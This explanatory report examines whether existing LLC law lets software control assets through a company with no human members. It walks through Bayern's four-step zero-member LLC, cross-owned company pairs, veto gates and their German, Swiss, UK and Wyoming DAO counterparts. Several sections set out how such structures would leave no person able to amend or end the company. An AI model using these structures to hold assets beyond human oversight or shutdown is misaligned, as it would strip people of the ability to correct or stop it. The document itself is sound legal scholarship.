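# Companies without human members: can an AI system control assets through existing company law?

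## What an LLC is, and what it means for one to have no members

A limited liability company (LLC) is a type of US company formed under a state statute. It is a legal person separate from its owners, who are called members. The members are not normally liable for its debts, and a private contract sets most of the rules for running the company.

Since 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that these statutes allow a founder to set up an LLC, bind it by contract to the decisions of a computer program, and then resign. The company would have no human members but could still hold property, make contracts and go to court. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes the result as "a very close surrogate for legal personhood" for software. No court appears to have ruled on such a company, so the debate is about the wording of the statutes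 and how judges would apply them.

### Why software needs a company

Only a person in the legal sense can sign a contract or bring a lawsuit. In Technical.ly's *AIs could soon run businesses*, the scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay divide legal persons into natural persons, who are human beings, and artificial persons, such as corporations, nonprofit organisations and LLCs. Software is neither. When a program places an order, the contract binds whoever uses the program. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* compares the program to a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions unexpectedly, its user is in the same legal position as the owner of a broken fax machine. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute on electronic contracts, calls programs that deal without a human reviewing each step "electronic agents", but its official commentary also treats them as tools.

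A program could run an online storage service by renting servers, selling space on them, collecting the fees and paying the server bills from that income. It may run for months without anyone intervening, but in law the customers and the money are its owner's, not the program's, and the owner owes the server bills.

If an LLC owns the service, the LLC is the party to every contract and owns all the money. The program still owns nothing, but if the LLC's rules require it to follow the program's decisions, the program controls an entity that can own property, which is enough for most practical purposes.

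Bayern uses "legal personhood" here to mean only that a person, system or entity is "recognized by law sufficiently to perform basic legal functions", such as owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued. An LLC that exists to own one garage is a legal person in this sense. He sets aside constitutional rights of the sort at stake in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court case on a company's religious objections. Legal personhood in this sense also does not imply that a program has feelings, or interests that others ought to respect.

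### How an LLC begins, runs and ends

Forming an LLC takes little paperwork. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, an authorised person signs a certificate of formation and files it with the Secretary of State, who keeps the company register. The certificate must give the company's name, the address of its registered office in Delaware, and the name and address of its registered agent, who accepts court papers on its behalf, but it need not name any owners. Once the certificate is filed, the company is a separate legal entity until the certificate is cancelled.

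The registered agent can be a Delaware resident, another company or the LLC itself, but the Delaware Code bars agents from doing the job solely over the internet or through a mail-forwarding service. The company must also give its agent the name, business address and telephone number of a natural person, such as an employee or designated agent, who is authorised to receive messages. A Delaware LLC therefore needs at least one human contact, though that person needs no power over the company.

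Most of the rest goes into the operating agreement, a private contract that sets out who runs the company and how. In Delaware it can be written, oral or implied. Nobody has to file it, and outsiders who deal with the company generally cannot read it. A member may be a human being or another company. Members can make the decisions themselves, in a member-managed LLC, or leave them to a manager, who need not be a member, in a manager-managed one.

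The statute fills whatever gaps the agreement leaves. Lawyers call a rule that the parties can replace a default rule, and one that they cannot change a mandatory rule. Much of the later argument depends on which rules are default and which are mandatory. Under Arizona Legislature's *Operating agreement* section, the agreement prevails where it conflicts with the statute, with listed exceptions. Iowa Code's *Operating agreement* section has a long list of exceptions. For example, the parties cannot remove the company's capacity to sue and be sued, change the rules on registered agents, or alter the grounds on which a court may dissolve the company.

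Arizona and Iowa both follow the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2014), a model text that state-appointed lawyers draft and recommend to legislatures. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern counts more than twenty states that base their LLC law on the act. Delaware and New York have their own statutes.

A member's exit from the company, for example by resignation, death or bankruptcy, is called dissociation. The company normally carries on as long as other members remain. Dissolution ends the company's ordinary business and begins a period of winding up, in which someone collects what the company is owed, sells its property and pays its debts. The company still exists during that period and can still sue. Under the Delaware Code, the company pays its creditors first, and whatever remains goes to the members unless the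 agreement provides otherwise.

When the last member leaves, the two events meet, and the states handle the moment differently:

- In Iowa, under the Iowa Code's *Events causing dissolution* (2026), the company dissolves once ninety consecutive days have passed without a member. People who hold rights to its payouts can prevent this by agreeing on a new member, who must join before the time runs out.
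- In Delaware the company dissolves as soon as it has no members, unless a new one arrives within ninety days or whatever other period the operating agreement sets. The law then treats the newcomer as having joined at the moment the last member left.
- In New York, according to New York State's *N.Y. Limited Liability Company Law Section 701*, the period is 180 days or another that the agreement sets. The last member's legal representative has that long to agree to continue the company and to the admission of a new member, unless the agreement provides otherwise.

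In this report, a memberless LLC is one that continues to exist after its last member has left. Bayern calls it a zero-member LLC.

### Who could stop the storage service

An "AI-run company" can refer to quite different arrangements, and who could shut the business down depends on the arrangement. Suppose Ruth forms a Delaware LLC to own the storage service and is its only member.

**The program advises.** Ruth manages the company. The program suggests prices and when to rent another server, and she approves or rejects each suggestion. She can ignore the program, switch it off or close the business at any time. If she had partners, the default rule would let members holding more than two-thirds of the interest in profits vote to dissolve the company. Any member or manager could also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve it on the ground that the business can no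 longer reasonably follow its operating agreement. This arrangement poses no problem under existing law. Gervais and Nay observe that large and small companies have already handed parts of their finance, personnel and network management to AI.

**The program manages, and Ruth stays on as member.** The operating agreement now obliges the company to rent, price and pay as the program determines. It is doubtful that the program could hold the title of manager, because the Delaware Code defines a manager as a "person", and its long list of persons, from human beings to trusts and governments, does not mention software. A careful drafter would write the program's authority into the agreement without calling it a manager. Ruth may do nothing for years, but she keeps final control because, by default, a sole member can rewrite the agreement at any time. Bayern considers this arrangement fragile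 for anyone who wants the program to be independent, since Ruth could also take the company's earnings for herself.

**The program controls, and there are no members.** Ruth resigns and nobody replaces her. Assuming for now that the company survives, no one is left to amend the agreement or vote to dissolve the company. The Court of Chancery can order dissolution for impracticability only on an application by or for a member or manager, and in Iowa only a member can apply, so that remedy is largely unavailable.

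Outsiders can still take action against an LLC that has no members. Delaware's Attorney General can ask the Court of Chancery to cancel the company's certificate for "abuse or misuse" of its powers, and the court can then appoint a trustee or receiver to wind it up. In Iowa the secretary of state can dissolve a company administratively. A registered agent in Delaware can resign, and if the company finds no successor within thirty days, it loses its certificate. Customers and whoever rents the company its servers can sue for what it owes them. Gervais and Nay stress that courts could order an AI-operated LLC, like any other, to pay damages or to stop what it is doing. If nobody appeared in court to defend the company, it would lose by default, so Bayern suggests that a founder might keep a lawyer on retainer from the start.

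If a memberless company pays its bills and harms nobody, no one can end it simply by choosing to. Ruth could have closed the storage service because she was bored with it. The Attorney General can act only if there is an abuse, and a creditor only if there is a debt. The registered agent has no particular reason to resign while the fees arrive on time.

Dissolving an LLC might not stop it from operating right away. Delaware's default rules give the task of winding up to a manager or, if there is none, to the members or someone they approve. The court can take over, but only at the request of a member, a manager, a member's personal representative or someone to whom a member has assigned an interest. A company with none of these could be legally dissolved while its program kept renting servers, until the state or an unpaid creditor intervened.

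### One state's company in another state

American courts apply the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state where a company was formed governs its internal matters, wherever it does business.

Suppose Ruth had formed her LLC in Iowa, its operating agreement replaced the ninety-day rule with a much longer period, and it now has no members. The company applies to register in Delaware so that it can run servers there. Under the Delaware Code, Iowa law governs the company's organisation and internal affairs, so Delaware's different rule for its own LLCs does not apply. Nor may Delaware refuse to register the company because the two states' laws differ. If a Delaware customer argued in a Delaware court that the company had ceased to exist when Ruth left, the judge would apply Iowa's statute.

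The doctrine covers only the company's internal affairs. If the storage service defrauded its Delaware customers, being formed in Iowa would be no defence. It also could not carry on the business of banking in Delaware, just as a Delaware LLC could not.

Bayern infers that one permissive state would be enough for the whole country. Gervais and Nay agree and add "possibly worldwide", which is more speculative because each foreign country has its own rules for recognising companies from abroad. Even within the United States, no court seems to have considered whether the states' courtesy of recognising each other's companies extends to a company with no members.

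### Human fronts and beneficial owners

Instead of leaving the storage company without members, Ruth could more simply pay her neighbour Colin a small fee to be its member on paper, while the program went on making every decision. Colin would then be a human front, or nominee, meaning a person named in the documents as owner, manager or signatory while an AI system is in charge. The law does not treat a nominee as irregular in itself, and Delaware's definition of a person includes nominees. Bayern mentions a cruder version, in which a promoter gives a false name for the member, and he considers this very hard to detect.

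On paper, Colin is in the same position as Ruth was when she stayed on and let the program manage the company. He is the sole member and could rewrite the agreement at any time. He is a front if he never would, or if a side contract forbids it, but no public file records either fact.

A company's beneficial owner is the human being who actually owns or controls it, regardless of who is named in its papers. If Colin acts on Ruth's instructions, she is the beneficial owner. If he acts on the program's instructions, it is hard to say who the beneficial owner is, because the party in control is not a human being. Banks and public authorities that check identities still ask for one.

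### What is in dispute

Scholars disagree about whether LLC statutes permit a company with no members. Delaware defines an LLC as a company "having 1 or more members", but its dissolution section provides for a period when the company has none. Bayern reads the waiting periods before a memberless company dissolves as default rules that an operating agreement can lengthen or remove. Iowa's statute gives him some support, because its list of rules that an agreement cannot change omits the ninety-day period. The Delaware and New York statutes are harder to reconcile with his reading, since both describe the period as time for a new member to join. Matthew Scherer, his most persistent critic, maintains that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC.

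They also disagree about whether anyone would stop such a company. Scherer expects courts not to allow it. Bayern doubts that a case would reach a judge before the company had done a great deal of business, and asks who would have the right to bring one.

Bayern accepts that legislatures could close the gap by repealing the provisions he relies on. But if they only required every LLC to name a member, Ruth could still telephone Colin.

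## The argument that current statutes already permit it

The argument began with an essay on digital money, *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014). Bayern observed that a program could now control wealth with no person behind it, and he proposed the memberless LLC as a legal form for such programs. In later articles he turned the proposal into a four-step procedure and defended his reading of the statutes.

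### Software that holds money

Programs routinely traded large sums on financial markets long before bitcoin, but they used accounts in the name of a person or a company, and banks have to verify who their customers are. Bitcoin works without a bank. Computers across the internet maintain a shared record of payments, and anyone with the secret key to some coins can spend them. The network cannot check whether a human is using the key.

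Bayern's main example is much like the storage service, except that the program takes payment and pays its suppliers in bitcoin. A program could likewise run a network of vending machines by paying people to install and restock them. The scheme works only where customers and suppliers accept bitcoin, but even in 2014 Bayern regarded the engineering as a fairly minor problem.

It is less obvious why anyone would build such a business and give up the profit. Bayern suggests that some programmers would do it for the technical challenge, and that customers might pay to launch a service that charges no more than it costs to run. Bayern, Burri and colleagues, in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, add the example of a wealthy founder who wants to preserve an archive forever and trusts software more than future trustees to do it.

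Having the key to some coins is different from legally owning them. If a thief copied the key and took the coins, an LLC could sue, but the program could not. Bayern credits the idea of a company that nobody owns to the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen, who in 1986 imagined a corporation that buys back all its own shares. Bayern added a practical way to reach that result, using LLC statutes and software.

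Bitcoin made the idea more practical, but the legal argument does not depend on it. If the argument is right, a memberless LLC can own dollars, land or patents as well as bitcoin.

### How a contract can follow a program

Bayern (2016) supplied the general premise in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, an article that first appeared in 2015. Bayern argued that an enforceable agreement "can give legal effect to the arbitrary discernible states of an algorithm". A state here is anything observable about the program, such as a figure it has calculated or an entry in its log.

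Parties to a contract can attach consequences to almost any event, and they already attach them to the output of software. Bayern gives the example of business owners whose pay depends on a complex formula. Software does the whole calculation, and perhaps no human understands its details, but the owners can still enforce the result because their agreement makes it binding.

The storage service needs only a wider clause of the same kind. If an operating agreement can require a company to pay whatever amount a formula produces, it can also require the company to rent a server whenever the program orders one. Bayern and colleagues call this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle".

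The output must be verifiable, meaning that a court can establish what it was. Bayern takes the term from economists who study contracts. The storage program would meet this test if it logged and digitally signed every order. It might fail if two copies issued conflicting orders and nobody could tell which copy the agreement referred to.

Verifiability is a much easier requirement to meet than intelligence. Lawrence Solum considered in 1992 whether an AI could serve as a trustee, and he thought the first question would be whether it was competent. Bayern's technique does not raise that question, because a simple price-setting script would be enough. Bayern adds that the "algorithm" need not be software, since people could carry out the procedure by hand.

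He chose the LLC because older forms of business require people to stay involved. The Model Business Corporation Act, the uniform text for ordinary corporations, requires a board of human beings. Shareholders can agree to run a corporation differently, but under the act they cannot agree to have no shareholders, and a sole shareholder could probably revoke the arrangement at any time. A general partnership needs at least two persons to form and does not limit their liability. An LLC needs only one founder, and a private agreement governs most of what happens afterwards.

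### The four steps

Bayern sets out the procedure as follows:

1. The founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as the software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the company any hardware that the software depends on, and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

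Suppose Ruth follows these steps for the storage service, filing the certificate and becoming the sole member. This is routine today, but single-owner companies were once controversial. Bayern quotes Warner Fuller, who wrote in 1938 that American statutes had hardly ever expressly authorised a corporation with one owner, and did not seem to have been written with one in mind. Businesspeople used the form anyway, and judges generally accepted it. Bayern expects company law to accommodate the memberless company in a similar way. The precedent only partly supports him, because a company with one owner still has somebody in charge.

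Transferring the assets is equally uncontroversial, since LLCs routinely own physical and intangible property. Ruth assigns the company the copyright in the program, the web address and the keys to any bitcoin, and moves the server contracts into its name. If she skipped this step, she could still forbid the company to use her program, or cancel the servers, since they would be rented in her name.

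The operating agreement needs more care. Ruth would be the only person to sign it, but under the Delaware Code an agreement can be enforceable even if the company has only one member and the agreement only one party. It is harder to say whom the agreement would bind after she leaves. In an earlier version of the steps, Bayern and colleagues suggest that the company might enter into the agreement alongside its founder, so that the company would remain a party after the founder left. Delaware also allows an operating agreement to give rights to outsiders, so Ruth could, for example, give customers an enforceable right to retrieve their files if the service closes.

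Ruth would also have to decide what happens to the profits. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, the 2006 text Bayern mostly relies on, any payouts go by default in equal shares to current and former members. She would therefore keep a claim on the company's money after resigning. Bayern notes that the agreement can easily override this default. A founder who wants the company to be independent would need to override it, because in Iowa people with rights to payouts can bring in a new member.

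### Whether the agreement is too vague to enforce

Courts do not enforce a promise if they cannot work out what was promised. Lauren Scholz, a colleague of Bayern's, argued in 2017 that contracts which leave matters to an algorithm may be too indefinite to enforce. She was writing about algorithmic contracts in general, but Bayern recognised that her argument could apply to his operating agreement.

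If the objection succeeded, the clause that ties the company to the program would have no effect, and the statute's default rules would apply instead. In a member-managed LLC, those rules give management to the members. After Ruth left, the company would have no members and therefore no way to make decisions.

Bayern replies that modern contract law already enforces agreements far less definite than this one, and that Ruth can make the agreement as definite as a court requires. She could replace the provision that the company "acts as the program thinks best" with one that it rents one more server from a listed supplier whenever the disks are 80 per cent full and the program has issued a signed order. That clause is hardly different from a pay formula. But each added detail narrows what the program can do, and a detailed agreement may fit the business badly in ten years, when no member is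 left to amend it.

Ordinary practice supports his first reply. Many operating agreements make clear that a manager will run the business without specifying what the manager will decide, and nobody considers them void for that reason. The comparison is imperfect, because a human manager normally owes the company duties of loyalty and care, which a judge can use to assess a decision, and a program owes none. Still, the objection seems to be a reason to draft carefully rather than proof that the technique is impossible. Most of the dispute has been about Ruth's departure instead.

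### When the last member leaves

An ordinary business owner might take any of Ruth's first three steps. By resigning without a successor, she tries to make permanent a situation that the statutes treat as temporary, and Matthew Scherer says the courts would stop her at this point.

Bayern starts from the observation that companies without members already occur. In the 2014 essay he describes an LLC that holds a family's assets. When the surviving parent dies, the children who meet some condition have thirty days to choose to become members. The company may have no members during that time, but it still owns the family's property. Bayern adds that if it had employees, they could keep working while the family settled the succession, and he doubts that anyone would object.

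The uniform act and Virginia's statute also let a founder form a company that has no members yet. Lawyers use this to keep "shelf" companies ready for future clients. Bayern accepts that a company waiting for its first member differs from one that trades indefinitely without any. But he argues that the drafters of these statutes knew about companies without members and chose to allow them for some purposes.

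Each statute's wording determines what happens when the last member leaves. The table compares the uniform act with Delaware law as of September 2026 and New York law as of July 2026.

| Text | When no member remains | Default period | What the operating agreement can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Uniform LLC Act, section 701(a)(3) | The company continues for the period and then dissolves | 90 consecutive days | Apparently the whole rule, because it is not on the list of mandatory rules |
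| Delaware Code, section 18-801(a)(4) | The company dissolves unless a new member joins within the period | 90 days | The length of the period and the way a new member joins; doubtful whether it can dispense with a new member |
| New York State, section 701(a)(4) | The company dissolves unless the last member's legal representative agrees in writing, within the period, to continue it and to the admission of a new member | 180 days | The length of the period; unclear whether it can dispense with a new member |

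Under the uniform act, one of the events that dissolve a company is "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". If Ruth resigned on 1 March without changing the agreement, the company would continue until 30 May and then dissolve. Bayern infers from this clause that a company can exist without members, since otherwise there would be nothing to dissolve on the ninetieth day. Bayern also concludes that Ruth can replace ninety days with a thousand years or delete the rule, because it is not on the act's list of mandatory rules.

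The statute's silence may mean only that the drafters forgot, as Bayern himself acknowledged in 2014 when he wrote "Perhaps this is an oversight". Two facts make that less likely. The list of mandatory rules includes other grounds for dissolution, such as a member's application to a court over fraud or oppression, so the drafters had considered which grounds to protect. A later official comment on the section, which Bayern cites, also describes everything in the section as a default rule except dissolution by a court or by a state agency. The comment is not part of the statute, but judges often consult such comments when interpreting uniform acts.

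Ruth would need to check the version in force in her own state. Iowa's supports Bayern about as much as the model does. The remaining doubt is whether the drafters intended the statute to be used this way. They may have made the period adjustable so that a family could take a year to find a successor, without imagining that anyone would use it to have no successor at all.

**Delaware.** Delaware Code's *§ 18-801. Dissolution* is less favourable to the argument. Under it, a company dissolves "at any time there are no members" unless somebody joins in time. The last member's personal representative can agree to continue the company and to become a member or nominate one, which suits a death better than a resignation. Alternatively, a new member can join under a clause in the operating agreement written for this situation. Either must happen within "90 days or such other period" as the agreement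 provides.

Ruth could therefore write five hundred years into the agreement instead of ninety days. It would be harder for her to avoid the need for a new member. The Delaware rule on dissolution by a vote of the members begins with "unless otherwise provided" in the agreement, so the whole rule is optional. In the rule on companies without members, those words appear only in the part about the personal representative, and nothing similar qualifies its opening statement that the company dissolves.

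A very long period would also leave the company's status uncertain. If someone joined during the period, they would count as a member from the day Ruth left, and the company would never have dissolved. If nobody joined, it would have dissolved on the day she left. A judge hearing a case in the tenth year could not know whether the company had dissolved. Bayern could cite Delaware's declared policy "to give the maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". The company's opponent could reply that the period exists to give people time to find a successor, and that nobody was looking for one.

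Another Delaware provision lets an operating agreement set out how to revoke a dissolution, so Ruth could try writing that an order from the program is enough. However, the rest of the section concerns members, their representatives and people who have acquired their interests, so it gives little support to revocation by software.

Bayern has described New York's statute as even more suggestive than the uniform act. In his 2019 blog post, he wrote that it "explicitly permits an LLC with no members to exist" for 180 days or any other period set in the operating agreement. His quotation leaves out a condition in New York State Senate's *§ 701. Dissolution* (2014), which requires the last member's legal representative to agree in writing. An operating agreement that extended the period to five hundred years would give the representative longer to agree, but would not remove the requirement.

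His best answer would be that the words "unless otherwise provided in the operating agreement" come before the whole exception. The grammar allows a generous reading, under which Ruth could replace the exception with one that lets the company continue with no new member. It also allows a stricter reading, under which she could only alter or remove the exception, and removing it would leave the rule that a company without members dissolves.

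The argument is strong under the uniform act and considerably weaker in Delaware and New York. But under the internal affairs doctrine, Bayern needs only one state that has the favourable wording and whose courts apply it as written. He also describes ways to keep a nominal member with no practical power, by having two companies own each other or by writing veto gates into the agreement.

Bayern has a fallback argument in case a court decides that Ruth's resignation dissolved the company. Dissolution begins the winding up, which can last for years, and people who are not members can carry it out under contracts they made in advance. Bayern concludes that an algorithm could control even a dissolved company, at least for the purposes of winding up. The company could do much less, however. Under the Delaware Code, winding up means gradually closing the business and setting money aside for claims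 that are likely to emerge within ten years, which does not permit the company to sign up new storage customers.

### What the argument leaves in place

Bayern's claim is only about who governs the company internally. Regulators, creditors and courts have the same powers over it as over any other LLC, and a court can enter a default judgment if the company does not respond to a lawsuit.

A program therefore needs some way to find out that somebody has sued its company. In the 2014 essay, Bayern suggests that courts could send documents electronically with a digital signature that software can check, and the program could then hire a lawyer. He also suggests that a state could allow such companies if they pay a yearly fee, maintain an electronic address for court papers and satisfy any judgments against them. He considers this very close to how states already treat LLCs.

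Limited liability also would not protect Ruth from responsibility for her own wrongdoing. If she released an unreasonably dangerous program, the people it injured could sue her for negligence whether or not she had formed a company and left it. Bayern infers that a selfish developer may have little reason to set up an LLC. He suggests that future statutes could make the company alone responsible for harm done by the software, to encourage developers to use a proper legal structure.

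Bayern separates what the statutes mean from whether they are wise. He does not argue in the 2019 essay that legislatures should keep them as they are. He also leaves open whether companies run by software would make fraud too hard to police, given that fraud requires human intent. In their joint work, Bayern and colleagues are more cautious about the law, acknowledging that LLC statutes often do not permit or envision this kind of entity and describing the result of the steps as only "potentially" a perpetual LLC.

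Software cannot carry out the procedure by itself, because someone with legal personhood has to form the company and adopt the agreement. Bayern (2021), in *In the Company of Robots*, says that any existing natural or legal person can do this. A human must therefore start the first such company. But a memberless LLC would itself be a legal person, so if Bayern is right, it could apparently form the next one without a human founder.

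## Other structures that lead to the same result

Ruth's resignation is the weakest of the four steps, because in Delaware and New York the company seems to need a new member eventually. Bayern's two ways of keeping a nominal member avoid this problem. He expects both to be less controversial than a company with no members, and he thinks either would work even if courts rejected his reading of the dissolution rules.

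### Two companies that own each other

In cross-ownership, two companies are each other's members. Ruth would set it up like this:

1. She forms two companies, Alder LLC and Birch LLC, and is at first the only member of both.
2. She gives each an operating agreement that binds it to the storage program's decisions.
3. She makes Birch a member of Alder, and Alder a member of Birch.
4. She resigns from both.

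Alder and Birch are now each other's only member, so no human has a vote in either company. The statutes require one member and allow that member to be a company, so the waiting period for a memberless LLC never starts.

A memberless company has no one left to amend its agreement. Here Birch, as Alder's sole member, can amend Alder's agreement, and Alder can amend Birch's, so the program could change both. To keep the rules as she wrote them, Ruth would have to restrict amendments in both agreements.

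Ordinary corporations cannot do this so easily. Suppose the directors of one corporation use its money to buy most of the shares in a second, and the second then buys shares in the first. The directors control how the second corporation votes, so they can re-elect themselves with shares bought with corporate money, and the outside shareholders may be unable to remove them. Delaware's corporation statute therefore denies a vote to shares that a corporation holds in itself, and to its shares held by another corporation if it holds a majority of the votes for that corporation's directors. If two corporations owned all of each other's shares, no share in either could vote, and nobody could elect a board.

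Typical LLC statutes have no such bar. Bayern explains that they generally do not deal with takeovers of publicly traded companies, the problem the bar was meant to solve. He adds that neither LLC would need to vote, because the operating agreements already commit both companies to the program's decisions.

The absence of a prohibition supports the structure less than express permission would, and a judge might still treat the pair as effectively a memberless company. But the judge would need a reason to disregard a member that the statute recognises. Even Matthew Scherer appears to accept that the structure could work in practice. Bayern quotes him as seeing no provisions that "would obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup".

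The two companies depend on each other. If Alder lost its registered agent and Delaware cancelled its certificate, Birch would have no member and would face the dissolution rules. Ruth could reduce this risk by adding a third company. She could also form the companies in different states, which, as Bayern points out, might make it harder for an opponent to obtain their documents or bring them before one court.

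### Members who can never agree

In 1992 three scholars writing as McNollgast used the term "veto gates" for the points at which opponents can stop a bill from becoming law. Bayern applies the term to rules in operating agreements that make it practically impossible for the members to change the existing arrangement. Mild versions are common, since many small companies require more than a simple majority for important decisions.

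Bayern's extreme version has 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and living far apart, who each accept a small fee to join. The agreement requires 990 of them to take part and agree before they can make any new business decision or amend the agreement. Twenty members accept a second small fee to vote against every proposal. Eleven refusals defeat a proposal, so the twenty could block any change even if nine of them broke their promise, and the company would keep following the program.

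Older corporation law would have made this difficult, because courts scrutinised voting agreements and statutes required annual shareholder meetings. LLC statutes usually require no annual meeting, and the Model Business Corporation Act now permits voting agreements even in corporations.

Ruth could use four members who liked the project instead of a thousand strangers. They could require their unanimous consent for any interference with the program and sign separate contracts not to interfere or ask a court to dissolve the company. Even a company with one member can restrict changes to its operating agreement. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, the agreement can make its own amendment depend on a condition or on an outsider's approval. Ruth could then remain the sole member without being able to rewrite the agreement whenever she liked.

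Unlike a memberless company, this one has members who could ask a court to dissolve it for deadlock. Courts seldom grant such requests, and they judge them by the company's operating agreement. In a 2010 case that Bayern cites, a New York appellate court said that deadlock justifies dissolution only if the company cannot operate effectively under that agreement to achieve its purpose. If the program ran the storage service well, a court applying that test might refuse to dissolve the company, however badly its members were deadlocked.

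Money is probably a greater threat to the arrangement. Suppose the company built up $50 million and the agreement gave each of the 1,000 members an equal share on dissolution. Each would stand to gain $50,000, far more than the fee for voting no, so somebody would have a strong reason to organise them. Four friends could reach the same agreement much more easily. Ruth could reduce the temptation by giving the members no claim to the assets, but she could not be sure that they would never unite. Bayern therefore treats veto gates as a matter of degree, because an agreement can make it harder for members to control the company but cannot make it impossible.

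### German, Swiss and British companies

Bayern and colleagues looked for similar structures in German, Swiss and British law as of 2017. They found no form as flexible as the American LLC. Some forms must by law keep at least one member, and most require a human on the governing body, whoever the members are.

**Germany.** The German limited liability company, or GmbH, dates from 1892, and a single founder has been able to form one since 1980. A GmbH can lose its only member, for example if the owner dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. German lawyers call this a *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, a "no-man" company, and have argued about it since Max Hachenburg published an article on it in 1915.

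Hachenburg thought a GmbH without members could continue indefinitely. Some writers hold instead that any transaction that would leave a GmbH without members is void. The prevailing opinion is that such a company can exist, but only for a transitional period before it dissolves. Its supporters disagree about whether dissolution begins automatically or someone has to start it.

One of the main objections to a permanent no-man company is that it has nobody to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues reply that software could make them. That is reasonable, but it does not address the complaint that such a company would evade the law of foundations. A more practical obstacle is that German law allows only natural persons to be directors of a GmbH, so even a GmbH with no members would need a human director. Some lawyers have challenged that rule on constitutional grounds, but in January 2016 the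 Constitutional Court upheld a similar restriction.

A Swiss stock corporation cannot own all its own shares, because it may not vote the shares it holds and nobody could then vote at the annual shareholders' meeting. The same reasoning rules out cross-ownership in which a subsidiary owns all of its parent. A Swiss limited liability company also cannot lawfully acquire all its own capital, directly or through a subsidiary.

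Both forms also need at least one human in charge, a director in the stock corporation and a managing officer in the limited liability company. Swiss law does not forbid this person from letting software make management decisions. However, the board of a stock corporation cannot delegate its duty of supreme oversight, and a court might not accept delegation to software as lawful. The director could then be liable for the program's decisions as if she had made them herself. Bayern and colleagues suggest that a shareholder could promise to cover her losses, which might make a passive director easier to find.

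**The United Kingdom.** A British company must have at least one director who is a natural person, so a program cannot run one alone. A limited liability partnership (LLP) is also a legal person separate from its members, but it needs no board and runs under a private agreement that nobody has to register. It must have at least two members, but both can be companies.

Two companies could form an LLP and agree that it will act as a program determines. Bayern and colleagues consider this the most promising British route. The LLP would have no human members, but each company, if British, would still need a human director.

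In a more speculative version, both members leave at the same moment. The LLP statute makes a member personally liable for letting the partnership trade for more than six months with fewer than two members, but here no member would remain. The statute also does not end the partnership automatically. Bayern and colleagues still expect the arrangement to be unstable. A creditor could ask a court to wind up the LLP even if it was solvent. Members must also authenticate the LLP's accounts, so without them it could not meet its filing duties, and the registrar could eventually strike it off.

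### Foundations and trusts

A foundation is a fund of property that a founder dedicates to a purpose. A Swiss foundation never has members, so there is no last member to remove. It can own and run a business, but not to make profit as an end in itself.

A foundation's purpose has to benefit somebody, which can be the general public, as when a foundation maintains a public garden. Ruth could probably set one up to provide affordable storage, and Bayern and colleagues think that both a storage service for its users and a permanent digital archive would qualify. A foundation that existed only to keep a program running might fail because it had no beneficiaries. Much would depend on how Ruth worded the purpose, and the authorities might require her to specify what the program would do.

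A Swiss foundation can give a program a legal structure without owners, but it comes with more supervision than the other forms. Its board of trustees must consist of human beings, at least three under the government's rules, and a public authority oversees the foundation permanently. Trustees who simply did whatever the program determined would risk liability for the results.

Trusts have attracted less attention in this debate. In *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, Reyes (2021) refers to her earlier proposal that some blockchain organisations could use a business trust, in which trustees hold a business's property for its beneficiaries. But the trust needs a trustee, and software cannot itself hold the property. If an LLC were the trustee, the question would again be who controlled that LLC.

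### Statutes for blockchain organisations

Several American states have written decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, into company law. DAOs are groups that manage their money and votes through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out the terms of an agreement automatically. Smart contracts usually run on a blockchain, a shared record like the one behind bitcoin. Vermont's statute allows an LLC to be governed "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology", and Bayern cites it as a sign that legislators are open to new structures.

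Wyoming went further with the *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* (Wyoming Legislature, 2021), which treated a DAO as a kind of LLC that could choose to be "algorithmically managed". The smart contract then managed the company unless the company's papers provided otherwise, and it overrode most conflicting terms in the articles filed with the state. *Wyoming's DAO Statutes* (Kashin, 2023) reports that the law drew criticism almost immediately and prompted similar bills in other states.

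The 2021 law helped Bayern's technique less than its language suggests. It explicitly approved management by software, which his technique otherwise has to achieve through the wording of an operating agreement. But it also required every DAO to have "one (1) or more members". It did not define who could be a member, although a drafting note from the Wyoming Legislature (2020) had invited the committee to consider whether an entity could hold a membership interest in an algorithmically managed DAO. It also did not provide for a DAO whose members had all left. Wyoming's general LLC act, which follows the uniform act, filled such gaps.

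Wyoming let an algorithmically managed DAO form only if someone could update its smart contracts, but left the procedure to the articles and the smart contracts themselves. Bayern and colleagues had pointed out that once the founders have gone, a company run by fixed code may be unable to adapt, and that a programmer brought in to repair the code could become the only person with real influence over the company, even though company law gives programmers no formal role.

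A year later, the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) tightened the rules. It dissolves a DAO if all its members have withdrawn or if it "is no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". Any interested party can ask a court to enforce this, whereas outsiders have no such right against an ordinary Delaware or Iowa LLC.

The same act dropped the choice between management by members and management by algorithm. According to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments*, a DAO can now combine the two to varying degrees. Under the current text of *Management* in the Wyoming Statutes, the members manage the DAO, either alone or together with the smart contracts, but the smart contracts can no longer manage it alone.

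A memberless DAO would clearly fail the 2022 test, and so would a pair of DAOs that owned each other and had no human members. Veto gates are harder to judge, because a court would have to decide whether a thousand people have "control" if they can block any action but cannot change anything. But Ruth could avoid the test altogether by forming an ordinary Wyoming LLC and writing the program into its operating agreement. The Wyoming Legislature made clear in 2021 that the DAO rules do not change the law for LLCs that do not choose DAO status.

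The *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) added a separate legal entity, known as a DUNA, that can own property and go to court. A DUNA can make a profit, but it must put the profit towards a nonprofit purpose and cannot pay dividends. Its governing rules can include smart contracts, and by default it exists forever.

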